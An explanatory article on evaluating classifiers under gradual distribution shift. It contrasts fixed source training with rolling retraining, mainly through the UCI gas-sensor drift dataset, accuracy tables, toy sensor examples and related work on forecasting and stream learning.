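# Fixed source training and rolling retraining: two ways to evaluate classifiers under gradual distribution shift

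## Gradual shift and the two protocols

Fixed source training and rolling retraining are two procedures for testing a classifier on data that changes slowly over time. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct class is already given, to assign each new input to one of a fixed set of classes. Under fixed source training, a researcher trains the classifier once, on the oldest data, and tests it on everything collected afterwards. Under rolling retraining, the researcher trains a new classifier for each period, using only data from the period just before. The same learning method can have very different accuracies on the same data under the two procedures. Both procedures became standard in research on electronic noses, which are arrays of gas sensors connected to a classifier that identifies the gas.

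Consider a simplified version of such a device, with one sensor and two gases. In the first month, ethanol gives readings between 8 and 12, and ammonia gives readings between 18 and 22. A classifier trained on these readings might put its cutoff at 15 and call anything above it ammonia. Now suppose the sensor's readings for both gases fall by one unit every month. In the second month ammonia reads 17 to 21, and the old cutoff still separates the gases perfectly. By the eighth month ammonia reads 11 to 15, so the old classifier calls all of it ethanol, and with equal numbers of the two gases its accuracy is 50%. Each month's labelled readings form a *batch*, and the batches are numbered in order of time. A change like this one, in which neighbouring batches are nearly alike but distant ones differ, is a *gradual distribution shift*.

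Several things can change between batches. The inputs may change while their relation to the classes stays the same. For example, if the laboratory starts using stronger ammonia, readings of 25 may appear for the first time, but a cutoff at 15 still classifies them correctly. The class proportions may also change, for example from half ammonia to nine samples in ten. Finally, the relation between inputs and classes may change. A reading of 12 indicated ethanol in the first month but indicates ammonia in the eighth, so no classifier that sees only the reading can be right both times. With x for the input and y for the class, these are changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x), respectively. They seldom occur alone. The fading sensor changes both p(x) and p(y|x), and a new mix of gases changes p(x) as well as p(y), even when the sensor works perfectly.

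That overlap makes the word "drift" ambiguous. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2015) defines drift as a difference between the input distributions of later batches and that of batch 1, and adds that the difference generally grows with the batch number. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula but calls the growth irregular. *Wasserstein Distance Learns Domain Invariant Feature Representations for Drift Compensation of E-Nose* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines drift as a change in the sensors' response to the same gas at different times. Only this last definition isolates changes in the sensors. Under the other two, a batch that is missing one gas counts as drifted even if every sensor works as it did on the first day.

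### The accuracy table

Both protocols take their numbers from one table. Its entry R[s,t] is the share of examples in the target batch t that a classifier trained on the source batch s labels correctly. The time gap is the distance between the two batches, measured in batches or calendar time. In the toy example, R[1,2] is 100% and R[1,8] is 50%. In batch 7, ethanol is at 2 to 6 and ammonia is at 12 to 16, so a classifier trained on that batch puts its cutoff near 9. It labels all of batch 8 correctly, so R[7,8] is 100%.

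In the five-batch table below, F marks the cells reported under fixed source training, R marks those reported under rolling retraining, and W marks within-batch accuracy.

| Source batch | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | F and R | F | F | F |
| 2 | – | W | R | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | W | R | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | W | R |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | W |

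Fixed source training reads along the first row from t = 2. Rolling retraining reads the cells R[t−1,t], one step above the diagonal. The diagonal itself, R[t,t], holds within-batch accuracy, and there the training and test examples have to be separate samples of the same batch, since a classifier could otherwise score well by memorising. Papers usually condense each protocol to an average, which for K batches is

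- fixed source training: (R[1,2] + R[1,3] + … + R[1,K]) / (K − 1)
- rolling retraining: (R[1,2] + R[2,3] + … + R[K−1,K]) / (K − 1)

The two averages share only one cell, R[1,2]. With ten batches, each protocol yields nine accuracies, and together they cover 17 of the 45 cells above the diagonal. Neither protocol includes cells such as R[3,7], which would show how well a classifier trained in the middle of the record performs on later batches. Cumulative training, which uses all earlier batches together, has no cell in the matrix.

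Cells below the diagonal pair a newer source with an older target. This does not happen in deployment, but the cells are useful for retrospective analysis. In *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, Liu and Tang (2013) ran classifiers on batches from before and after their training data to trace how useful each classifier is at different times.

### The gas-sensor drift dataset

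Most of this work uses data collected at the University of California, San Diego. Vergara, Vembu and colleagues exposed one array of 16 metal-oxide gas sensors to six gases over 36 months and published the 13,910 measurements, as described in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012). The resistance of a metal-oxide sensor changes when gas reacts with its heated surface, and the surface ages and picks up contaminants.

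*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes measurements from an array with four sensors of each of four commercial types, held in a 60 ml chamber with a constant flow of 200 ml a minute. Each measurement began with 50 seconds of clean dry air to set a baseline, followed by 100 seconds of air with one of the gases, then 200 seconds of clean air while the sensors recovered. The gases came in random order, and a computer controlled the sequence.

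Each sensor contributes eight numbers, or features, to a measurement, which makes 128 in all. Two describe the size of the resistance change, one of them in normalised form. The other six describe how the resistance rises and decays, by way of a running average

y[k] = (1 − α) y[k−1] + α (x[k] − x[k−1]),

where x[k] is the resistance at time step k and α sets how fast the average forgets. The makers took the maximum of y during the rise and the minimum during the decay, for α equal to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Concentrations run from 5 to 1,000 parts per million, and the classifier's task is to name the gas at any strength, so the readings vary a good deal even within a single batch.

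The dataset groups the months into ten batches. The counts below come from its page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013).

| Batch | Months | Ethanol | Ethylene | Ammonia | Acetaldehyde | Acetone | Toluene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 83 | 30 | 70 | 98 | 90 | 74 | 445 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 8–10 | 100 | 109 | 532 | 334 | 164 | 5 | 1,244 |
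| 3 | 11–13 | 216 | 240 | 275 | 490 | 365 | 0 | 1,586 |
| 4 | 14, 15 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 43 | 64 | 0 | 161 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 46 | 63 | 40 | 28 | 0 | 197 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 110 | 29 | 606 | 574 | 514 | 467 | 2,300 |
| 7 | 21 | 360 | 744 | 630 | 662 | 649 | 568 | 3,613 |
| 8 | 22, 23 | 40 | 33 | 143 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 294 |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 100 | 75 | 78 | 55 | 61 | 101 | 470 |
| 10 | 36 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 3,600 |

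The batches differ greatly in size, although the grouping was meant to spread the measurements as evenly as possible. Batches 7 and 10 hold just over half of all measurements, and batch 4 holds about 1%. Zhang and Zhang nonetheless weight every batch equally in their averages, so one error in batch 4 affects an average as much as 22 errors in batch 7.

The class proportions also vary widely from batch to batch. Ammonia makes up 43% of batch 2 but 7% of batch 4. Toluene is very rare in batch 2 and absent from batches 3, 4 and 5, so a classifier trained only on batch 5 has no examples of toluene, which accounts for 467 measurements in batch 6. Some researchers avoid this problem by dropping toluene and using the other five gases, as Liu and Tang did in their main comparison.

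The batches are also unevenly spaced in time. Batch 5 follows batch 4 by a month, whereas batch 9 combines data from months 24 and 30. The largest break comes just before batch 10, when the array stood without power for five months. Tao and colleagues describe the interruption as deliberate. *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble* (2015) explains that when the sensors are below their operating temperature, outside contaminants attach to the sensing layer, some of them irreversibly. The step from batch 9 to batch 10 is therefore hard to call gradual. Both protocols cross it, rolling retraining in its last cell.

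Accuracy within a single batch shows how hard the task is when the data have not had time to change. The older page for the same data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012), lists these accuracies from ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of a batch serves once as the test set for a classifier trained on the other nine. They range from 98.9% to 100% for batches 1 to 9. These values form the diagonal of the accuracy table, and they are so high that low accuracies in the other cells for those batches must come mostly from differences between batches. The page lists no such accuracy for batch 10, where it would be most useful.

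The record has a few errors that matter when comparing papers. In October 2013 the repository replaced the file for batch 10 because the last 120 of its 3,600 lines contained corrupted values, so anyone who had downloaded it earlier had the faulty version. The two pages also give different start dates. The older page's January 2007 is probably a mistake, since the other page's January 2008 fits a record of about 36 months ending in February 2011.

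The names of the gases are less certain than the totals. Dalageorgos (2024), in *Drift Detection in Gas Sensor Array at Different Concentration Levels*, counted the class codes in the data files and found that they differ from the documented counts. In batch 1, the code for ethanol appears 90 times rather than the documented 83, and the code for ethylene appears 98 times rather than 30. Zhang and Zhang's table lists the same six numbers in code order, but under a different sequence of gases that begins with acetone. The error may therefore be in the key that matches codes to gases, though Dalageorgos left the question open. Such an error would affect claims about a particular gas but not overall accuracy. Toluene has the same position in both orderings, so its absence from batches 3 to 5 is not in doubt.

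### Where Setting 1 and Setting 2 come from

Vergara and colleagues proposed an ensemble, a weighted vote among classifiers trained on different periods, rather than a single classifier that lasts three years. As Liu and Tang describe it, the method trains a separate support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates classes by a boundary with a wide margin, on each batch up to the current one, T. The weight of each machine depends on its accuracy on batch T, which makes sense if batch T+1 will resemble batch T more than it resembles older batches.

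Liu and Tang tested that assumption on batches 6 to 10 by training a classifier on only the previous batch and evaluating it on the current one. This is rolling retraining, though they did not use that name. A suitably weighted combination of older classifiers could usually do better. The comparison somewhat favored the combination, because Liu and Tang searched for the weights that gave the highest accuracy on the target batch itself. They called the previous-batch test "Setting 4" and used "Setting 1" for an ensemble built from batches 1 to 5, so the numbering that later became standard does not apply to their paper.

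The standard numbering arrived with domain adaptation, a family of methods for carrying a classifier from a source domain, where labels are plentiful, to a target domain with a different distribution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Drift Compensation for Electronic Nose by Semi-Supervised Domain Adaption*, believed they were the first to apply the idea to sensor drift. A method of this kind needs somebody to say which batch is the source and which the target, and the two protocols are two natural ways to choose the pair. Zhang and Zhang credit both to Liu and colleagues and state them explicitly:

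- Setting 1 keeps batch 1 as the training set and tests on batches 2 to 10.
- Setting 2 trains on batch K−1 and tests on batch K, for K from 2 to 10.

Later studies have not always run both settings. *A Suppression Method of Concentration Background Noise by Transductive Transfer Learning* (2020) describes training on batch 1 of these data and testing on batches 2 to 10, which is Setting 1. A few have used other splits. The two-dimensional ensemble paper took each of batches 1 to 5 in turn as the latest training batch and tested on all the batches that followed. Its single-classifier baselines trained on that latest batch alone, so their results fill 35 of the 45 cells above the diagonal, although only for five gases. The dataset is still in use, and is the primary benchmark in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks* (2026).

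Some results listed under a setting number come from classifiers that used more than the source batch. Zhang and Zhang's methods also use 20 to 50 labelled examples from the target batch. Their table for Setting 2 also includes the ensemble of Vergara and colleagues, whose members come from all the earlier batches. Strictly, neither kind of result is an entry R[s,t]. Plain classifiers trained only on one batch and tested on the next do fit the definition, and their accuracy on batch 2 must be the same under both settings.

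## What fixed source training measures

Fixed source training measures how well a single classifier, learned from one early sample, works as it ages and nobody supplies new labels. If f₁ is the classifier learned from batch 1, its accuracy at a time gap of g batches is

A(g) = P(f₁(x) = y), for a random example (x, y) from the conditions of batch 1 + g.

The table entry R[1,1+g] estimates A(g), and plotting the estimates against g gives the classifier's decay curve. The mean of this curve is the expected accuracy for a user who is equally likely to use the classifier during any later batch.

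The mean depends on where the record ends, and the ranking of methods can too. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* tracks several risk models over time using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, started with a higher AUC than a random forest, 0.843 against 0.839. Its AUC then fell faster, and by March 2019 the random forest had the higher AUC.

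The protocol best fits a device that the factory calibrates once and the owner never recalibrates, such as a cheap gas detector in a house with no reference gases. Some software is used in the same way. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* trained a model with a cutoff of 1 May 2014 and applied it unchanged at a series of later dates, starting in May 2015, to mirror how the Scottish health service will run the tool.

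An operator who can retrain a classifier can use the decay curve to help decide when to do so. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* describes classifiers that were trained on data from 2023 and tested on each of the next three half-years to find out whether regular updates would be necessary. For an operator who retrains every quarter, only the first three months of the curve matter, and a mean over three years would be a far too pessimistic estimate of performance.

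### From falling accuracy to harmful drift

It is tempting to go from "accuracy fell on later batches" straight to "drift harmed the classifier". Drift here means a change in the readings that a given class produces, p(x|y), as when a sensor ages. Written out, the inference needs four premises:

1. Accuracy on the later batches really is lower than within batch 1, by more than sampling error.
2. The later batches are no harder in themselves.
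3. The classes occur in the same proportions as before.
4. Batch 1 was large and varied enough that the classifier would have coped with the later examples if the sensors had stayed the same.

A dip of a few points in accuracy on batch 4 of the gas data may be only sampling error, because the batch has just 161 measurements. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% and the measurements are independent, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points on batch 4 and about 0.7 points on batch 10, which has 3,600 measurements.

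Differences in difficulty are a more serious problem, because fixed source training changes the test set at every step. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, avoided this problem by keeping the test period the same and varying the training period. In the accuracy table, this means reading down a column instead of along a row. Every classifier in a column is tested on the same examples, so none has an easier test.

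Within-batch accuracy, R[t,t], brings the same correction to a single row. The total fall splits into two parts:

R[1,1] − R[1,t] = (R[1,1] − R[t,t]) + (R[t,t] − R[1,t]).

The first bracket is how much harder batch t is than batch 1 when each batch has a classifier trained on it. The second is the accuracy lost on batch t by using the old classifier instead of one trained on batch t. Suppose accuracy is 95% within batch 1 and 70% when the same classifier is tested on batch 8. If a classifier trained on part of batch 8 reaches 80% on the rest of it, then 15 of the 25 lost points come from difficulty and 10 from the classifier's age. In the gas data, within-batch accuracies are near-perfect, so the first bracket is at most 1.1 points for batches 2 to 9, and the second premise holds for those batches.

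R[t,t] is an imperfect reference because it improves with batch size. Batch 7 has eight times as many measurements as batch 1, so part of the second bracket may come from having more data. Luu and colleagues dealt with this by training on periods of roughly equal size. Missing classes also distort the comparison. Batch 3 of the gas data contains no toluene, so a classifier trained on it cannot wrongly predict "toluene", whereas one trained on batch 1 can. This gives the fresh classifier an advantage unrelated to sensor ageing.

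*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports a drop in performance that harder data cannot easily explain. A classifier that was trained once and never retrained predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 over 52 weeks. Noisy labels or uninformative inputs pull AUC towards 0.5, the value for random ranking. An AUC that stays clearly below 0.5 means that the classifier ranks the cases backwards, so what it learned no longer fits the data.

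A changing class mix can lower accuracy even when each class looks exactly as it did before. A classifier that recognises 95% of ethanol samples and 70% of ammonia samples has an accuracy of 82.5% when the two are equally common, but 72.5% when nine samples in ten are ammonia. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each class, is a simple safeguard because it stays at 82.5% in both cases.

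Subtracting from R[t,t] does not remove this effect, because the fresh classifier has learned the new proportions. Luu and colleagues studied eight tasks, one of which was to identify the party of the US politician who wrote a tweet. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier trained on the 2015 tweets can improve its accuracy that year by favoring "Republican" in uncertain cases, but this bias would lower its score in 2020 even if neither party had changed its language. This task had the fastest decay of the eight, at 7.7 points a year on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.26 for restaurant reviews. It is unclear how much of the 7.7 points comes from the change in class mix.

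The data often changes in several ways at once. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trains models on radiology reports from 2017 and tests them on reports from 2018 to 2022. An audit found that the later period differed in patient age, the share of fractures, report length, vocabulary, and software versions. A fall in accuracy could therefore have at least five causes, and the accuracy curve alone cannot separate them.

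Errors on later batches can also come from gaps in the first batch. In the gas data, the first batch has 445 measurements from two months, including only 30 of one gas. High accuracy within batch 1 does not show that this is enough, because the held-out examples have the same gaps as the training examples. If a first batch contained ammonia only at low concentrations, a classifier could score 99% on it and still misclassify high concentrations a month later, just as it would have on the first day, even if the sensors had not drifted.

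*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* provides some evidence that the source period matters apart from its age. It trained the same kind of model on each single year from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. AUC was lowest for 2008, at 0.852, and highest for 2013, at 0.881. The most recent year, 2017, gave 0.878, which is close enough to the 2013 result that the difference may be noise. Still, newer training data did not reliably produce a higher AUC, and a researcher with data from only one of those years could not have known whether it was a good year to train on.

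### Why the curve need not fall steadily

Even when all four premises hold, the decay curve does not have the same shape as the drift. In the one-sensor example, the readings fall steadily by one unit a month. If they are evenly spread over their ranges, the old cutoff at 15 classifies everything correctly through month 4, when the lowest ammonia readings reach it. Accuracy then falls to 87.5% in month 5, 75% in month 6, 62.5% in month 7 and 50% in month 8, where it stays. Constant drift thus produces a plateau, a steep slope and another plateau. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that the sensors are stable, because the readings may be moving towards a boundary they have not yet reached.

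Curves can also rise. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, trained taggers to find names of people, places and organisations in tweets. The table below gives the F1 scores in later years for one tagger, based on the language model RoBERTa and trained on tweets from 2014. The bottom row gives the scores of taggers trained on tweets from the year just before the test year.

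| Training data | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Previous year | 67.5 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 80.0 |

Taggers from every training year did far better on 2019 than on 2018, so the 2019 tweets were evidently easier to tag. The ten-point rise in the top row therefore doesn't show that the tagger improved as it aged. On the 2019 tweets, it was still 2.2 points worse than a tagger trained on 2018. Agarwal and Nenkova call a fixed model's decline over time *temporal model deterioration* and the gain from retraining on newer data *temporal domain adaptation*. In their experiments, the gain appeared much more consistently than the decline.

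### The dependence on one starting point

Every score in the first row of the accuracy table comes from the same training sample. If batch 1 is a lucky sample, all the scores are too high together, and if it is unlucky they are all too low. A simple model makes the consequence plain. Let

R[1,t] = m(t) + u + e(t),

where m(t) is the accuracy on batch t averaged over many possible first batches, u is the luck of the one actually used, and e(t) is the luck of the test batch. Real luck would not help equally on every batch, as this model assumes, but the simplification does little harm here. If u has variance σᵤ² and the e(t) are independent with variance σₑ², the mean over K − 1 test batches has variance

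σᵤ² + σₑ² / (K − 1).

Only the second term shrinks as the record gets longer. If the standard deviations are 5 points for u and 3 for e(t), the standard error of the mean over nine test batches is 5.1 points. Wrongly treating the nine scores as independent would give 1.9. The scores would have a correlation of 0.74 with one another, so nine later batches provide much less evidence than nine independent ones would.

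Forecasters, who have long had this problem, call the last point of the training data the *forecast origin*. In a fixed-origin test, the forecaster fits a model once and predicts one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on from that point. In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster moves the origin forward and predicts again. Tashman (2000) compared such designs in the *International Journal of Forecasting* and concluded that rolling origins, refitted coefficients and multiple test periods make tests on individual time series more efficient and more reliable. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) relays two of Tashman's objections: a fixed origin yields only one forecast for each horizon, and the errors may reflect the peculiarities of one period. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) gives a similar reason for rolling the origin, namely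 that the model then faces different seasons, trends and shifts in level.

The first objection applies to classifiers too. A batch can supply thousands of predictions at the same time gap, but they all come from the same conditions. The 3,600 measurements in batch 10 of the gas data give a precise estimate of how the first classifier performs in month 36, after the five-month power cut, but only one observation of how a classifier performs nine batches after its training. A researcher using a rolling origin can also test more than one step ahead, by moving the starting point and following each classifier through all the remaining batches. This still measures how classifiers age, without relying on batch 1 alone.

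Fixed source training also complicates statistical tests for comparing two methods. McCracken found that a standard test of whether two forecasting methods are equally accurate is not valid under the fixed scheme, even in very large samples. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, warn that results depend on where the researcher divides the data, and are hard to interpret if the researcher may have tried several splits. The gas-sensor literature mostly avoids this last problem because Setting 1 always starts from batch 1, but this also means that any chance peculiarities in that batch's 445 measurements affect every paper's results.

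### Repeating the test from several starting points

The remedy is to train on several different batches and follow each classifier forward. Averaging the results at each time gap gives

Ā(g) = (R[1,1+g] + R[2,2+g] + … + R[K−g,K]) / (K − g).

With ten batches, the average at a gap of one uses nine cells, but the average at a gap of nine uses only one, R[1,10]. Repetition therefore helps least at the largest gaps, which might matter most to a manufacturer. Agarwal and Nenkova used this kind of design, training on one period at a time and testing on every later one, with all periods cut to the same size. The two-dimensional ensemble study used a similar design on the gas data, with five starting batches.

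*Anchor PCA* (Seiter, Fries and colleagues, 2026) repeats its test on the same gas data with six different training periods. The method is a variant of principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses many features into a few directions that preserve as much of the variance as possible. Ordinary PCA on the pooled batches can favour a direction along which the data vary strongly in only one or two batches. Anchor PCA favours directions that matter in all of them, in the hope that these will also matter later. For each last source batch s from 3 to 8, Seiter and colleagues fitted both methods on batches 1 to s and tested them on all later batches. They did this with 10, 20 and 30 directions, which makes 18 comparisons.

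The version of Anchor PCA that prioritizes agreement between batches preserved more variance in the later batches than the pooled method in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Both exceptions had s = 8, where only batches 9 and 10 remain for testing. With 20 directions, the pooled method preserved 94.8% of the variance in batch 9, while Anchor PCA preserved 68.1%. In batch 10, Anchor PCA preserved more, 95.9% compared with 92.7%. If Seiter and colleagues had tested only s = 8, one unusual batch would have reversed their conclusion.

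Unlike a set of fixed-source rows, this design pools all batches up to s into the source, so a later start also brings more training data. It also scores the splits by preserved variance, and Seiter and colleagues report classification accuracy only for s = 6. The six splits overlap heavily, with batches 1 to 3 in every source and batches 9 and 10 in every test set, so 16 wins out of 18 is weaker evidence than it would be from 18 independent trials.

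### Models tested at many ages

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran the idea on a far larger scale. They took 32 datasets: temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks. To each they applied four kinds of model, namely a penalised linear regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network, for 128 pairs in all. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each with a random launch date t₀ and a random age dT. The model learned from the year of data that ended at t₀ and then made predictions dT days later. The outcome was the relative error

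E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, so a value of 2 means that the error has doubled since launch.

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. Some models got worse gradually. Others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, or kept a reasonable median error while their worst errors grew. Errors on some of the airport and hospital data rose and fell in a yearly cycle. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger error cycle, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year of data. Batch 1 of the gas data covers only two months, so classifiers trained on it might also be sensitive to the starting season.

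All of these tasks are regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, so the 91% does not estimate how often classifiers decay. There is reason to expect a different rate for classifiers. In the one-sensor example, the classifier makes no mistakes until month 5, but a model estimating concentration from the same fading readings would grow less accurate from month 2.

The relative error also compares the model with its own past, not with a fresh model at the later date. In the accuracy table, the comparison with its past would be between R[1,t] and R[1,1]. Random launch dates average out ordinary ups and downs in difficulty but do not remove a trend. If a stock's price doubles, the same percentage error produces four times the squared error, and the model appears to have aged. Such growth may account for some of the 91%.

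On one dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year while the linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. The result also fits a more modest reading, that a model gets worse only if the data change and the model is sensitive to that change.

Later work has extended the design to classifiers and accounts better for differences in difficulty between years. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of clinical models, defines ageing as the relative loss in AUC against a model trained and validated in the same target year (R[t,t]), averaged over the available years to include several starting points.

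In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested image and text classifiers on every combination of training cutoff and test period, and averaged the decay curves over all the cutoffs. One task was to tell male from female students in US yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. The best convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns in an image, reached about 93% accuracy within their training period and lost almost 14 points on later years. The smallest plain network started at about 69% and lost 7 points.

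Two features of the design make those numbers harder to interpret. Each network learned from all the data up to its cutoff, so later networks had more examples as well as newer ones. Agarwal and Nenkova trained on single periods to separate those two effects. The average over future cells also gives more weight to recent periods, because more cutoffs precede them, while the within-period average counts each period once. If recent portraits are harder to classify, the figure for decay therefore includes some of that difficulty.

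## What rolling retraining measures

Rolling retraining measures how well a maintenance routine works. The operator builds a new classifier from each batch, uses it on the next batch and then throws it away. If fₜ₋₁ is the classifier that a method learns from batch t−1, its accuracy one batch ahead is

B(t) = P(fₜ₋₁(x) = y), for a random example (x, y) from the conditions of batch t.

The table entry R[t−1,t] estimates B(t), and the reported score is the mean of these estimates for t = 2 to K. The score describes a learning method applied on a fixed schedule, not any one classifier. After testing a classifier on batch t, the researcher trains the next one on only that batch, using all its labels.

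Training may include a search for the best settings. For the gas data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the settings that worked best for a support vector machine within each batch. The penalty on training errors ranges from 1 for batch 4 to 1,024 for batch 8. An operator who rebuilds the classifier anyway would probably retune it. Zhang and Zhang kept the penalties in their own methods constant, so their scores measure retraining without retuning.

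Rolling retraining uses every batch except the first and last twice, once for testing and once for training. An unusual batch can therefore affect two neighbouring scores, whereas under fixed source training an unusual batch 1 affects all nine. The earlier calculation assumed standard deviations of 5 points from variation between training batches and 3 points from variation between test batches. With the same figures, the standard error of the rolling mean would be √((5² + 3²)/9), or 1.9 points, if the nine steps were independent, compared with 5.1 points for the fixed protocol. Using batches twice makes the steps somewhat dependent, so the true standard error may be higher.

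### Rebuilding a classifier and updating one

Researchers who study data streams, in which examples arrive continuously, use a similar test. In *test-then-train* evaluation, also called *prequential* (short for "predictive sequential"), each new example first tests the current model and then trains it. Dawid (1984) set out the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. *Prequential Analysis*, the summary of a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, contrasts it with cross-validation, where two observations can each help predict the other. Sequential tests avoid this, and so does rolling retraining, where batch 3 helps predict batch 4 but never the reverse.

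The difference lies in what the model retains. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, define the prequential error after i examples as

P(i) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eᵢ) / i,

where eₖ is 1 if the model got example k wrong and 0 otherwise. A single model evolves along the whole stream, and its prediction for example 10,000 may draw on all 9,999 examples before it. Under rolling retraining, nothing from batch t−2 or earlier can influence the prediction for batch t. A good test-then-train score is therefore no evidence that the latest batch would have been enough on its own.

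The prequential error also overstates the current model's error rate, because it includes mistakes made before the model had learned much. If a model gets half of its first 100 examples wrong and a tenth of the next 900, its prequential error is 14%, although its current error rate is 10%. Gama and colleagues suggest computing the error over a sliding window of recent examples, or multiplying the weight of old errors by a fading factor at every step. With a factor of 0.995, an error from 3,000 examples ago has a weight of about 3 in 10 million.

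Both corrections discard old errors but do not change how the model is trained. Rolling retraining discards old training data but weights every batch's score equally. It does not have the same warm-up problem, because every classifier trains on a full batch before its test. However, its classifiers do not accumulate training data from batch to batch. Gama and colleagues prove that, if the data do not change and the examples are independent, the prequential error of a suitable learner approaches the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. Rolling retraining offers no such guarantee even without drift, because each classifier trains on only 500 examples.

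Researchers also use versions in between. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes prequential tests on blocks of data, in which the training set either grows by one block at each step or slides forward, dropping the oldest block. Rolling retraining is the sliding version with a window of one block. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) applies test-then-train to chunks of data, partly because this does not penalize early mistakes.

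The practice of updating one model dates from a time when storing a stream was expensive. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, still describe test-then-train as standard practice, but cite evidence that retraining an ordinary classifier on stored examples often predicts better than the incremental methods designed for streams. If so, retraining is a realistic way to run a system as well as a convenience for experimenters.

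### From stable accuracy to robustness

Suppose a method has an accuracy of about 95% at every step of a three-year record under rolling retraining. Although the sensors changed a great deal over those three years, this result doesn't show that a single classifier is robust to that much drift, because there were nine classifiers and each had to cope with only one step of change.

In the one-sensor example, each new cutoff is three units below the weakest ammonia reading, and the readings fall by only one unit before the next test. So the rolling score is still perfect in month 8, when the month 1 classifier is right only half the time.

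Rolling scores can stay perfect however much change accumulates across batches. For example, two sensors' readings, plotted against each other, might put two gases on opposite sides of a circle. Each gas is spread over an arc of 60 degrees either side of its centre, and the boundary between them runs through the middle of the circle. If the whole pattern turns by 20 degrees per batch, every reading is still on the correct side of the previous batch's boundary, so each rolling score is 100%. After nine steps the pattern has turned by 180 degrees and the gases have changed places, so R[1,10] is 0% even though the rolling average is 100%.

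A high score is also possible without drift. In the one-sensor example, rolling accuracy is 100% whether the readings fall by two units a month, by one, or not at all. Crediting the method with withstanding drift therefore requires separate evidence that the data drifted, such as a decline along the first row of the accuracy table, provided that decline passes the necessary checks.

A flat curve also doesn't mean that drift is harmless. If the readings fall by five units a month, the ammonia readings in month 2 run from 13 to 17, so half of them are below the old cutoff of 15 and accuracy is 75%. Retraining then moves the cutoff down by five units, the readings fall by another five, and accuracy is 75% again. The curve is flat because each new classifier is trained afresh and then loses the same amount of accuracy to the next month's drift.

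An average can also hide a failed step. Eight scores of 100% and one of 20% have a mean of 91%, but an operator might care much more about the one failure, especially if it came after an event that could recur. In the gas data, the step from batch 9 to batch 10 crosses the five months without power, but it has the same weight in the average as the step from batch 4 to batch 5, which covers about one month.

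A consistently high rolling score shows only that the retraining routine should continue to work if full sets of labels keep arriving on the same schedule and future steps are no more disruptive than those in the record. To learn how much drift a classifier tolerates, researchers have to test it two, three or more batches ahead without retraining it.

### Missing classes and small training batches

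Low rolling scores need the same care, because they can have causes other than drift. A classifier normally predicts only classes that appear in its training data. Its accuracy on batch t can therefore be no higher than

1 − (the share of batch t that belongs to classes absent from batch t−1).

In the gas data, batch 5 has no toluene, so a classifier trained only on it gets all 467 toluene measurements in batch 6 wrong. Its accuracy on batch 6 is therefore at most 1,833/2,300, or 79.7%. Balanced accuracy, which averages over the six gases, can be at most 83.3%. In Zhang and Zhang's published comparison, the only methods that exceeded 79.7% accuracy also learned from labelled examples from batch 6.

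Fixed source training has no such ceiling on batch 6, because batch 1 includes 74 toluene measurements, though the classifier may still do badly. For rolling retraining, the ceiling at this one step limits the average over all nine steps to 97.7%. Weighting every measurement equally, instead of every batch, would lower the limit to 96.5%, because batch 6 is one of the larger test sets.

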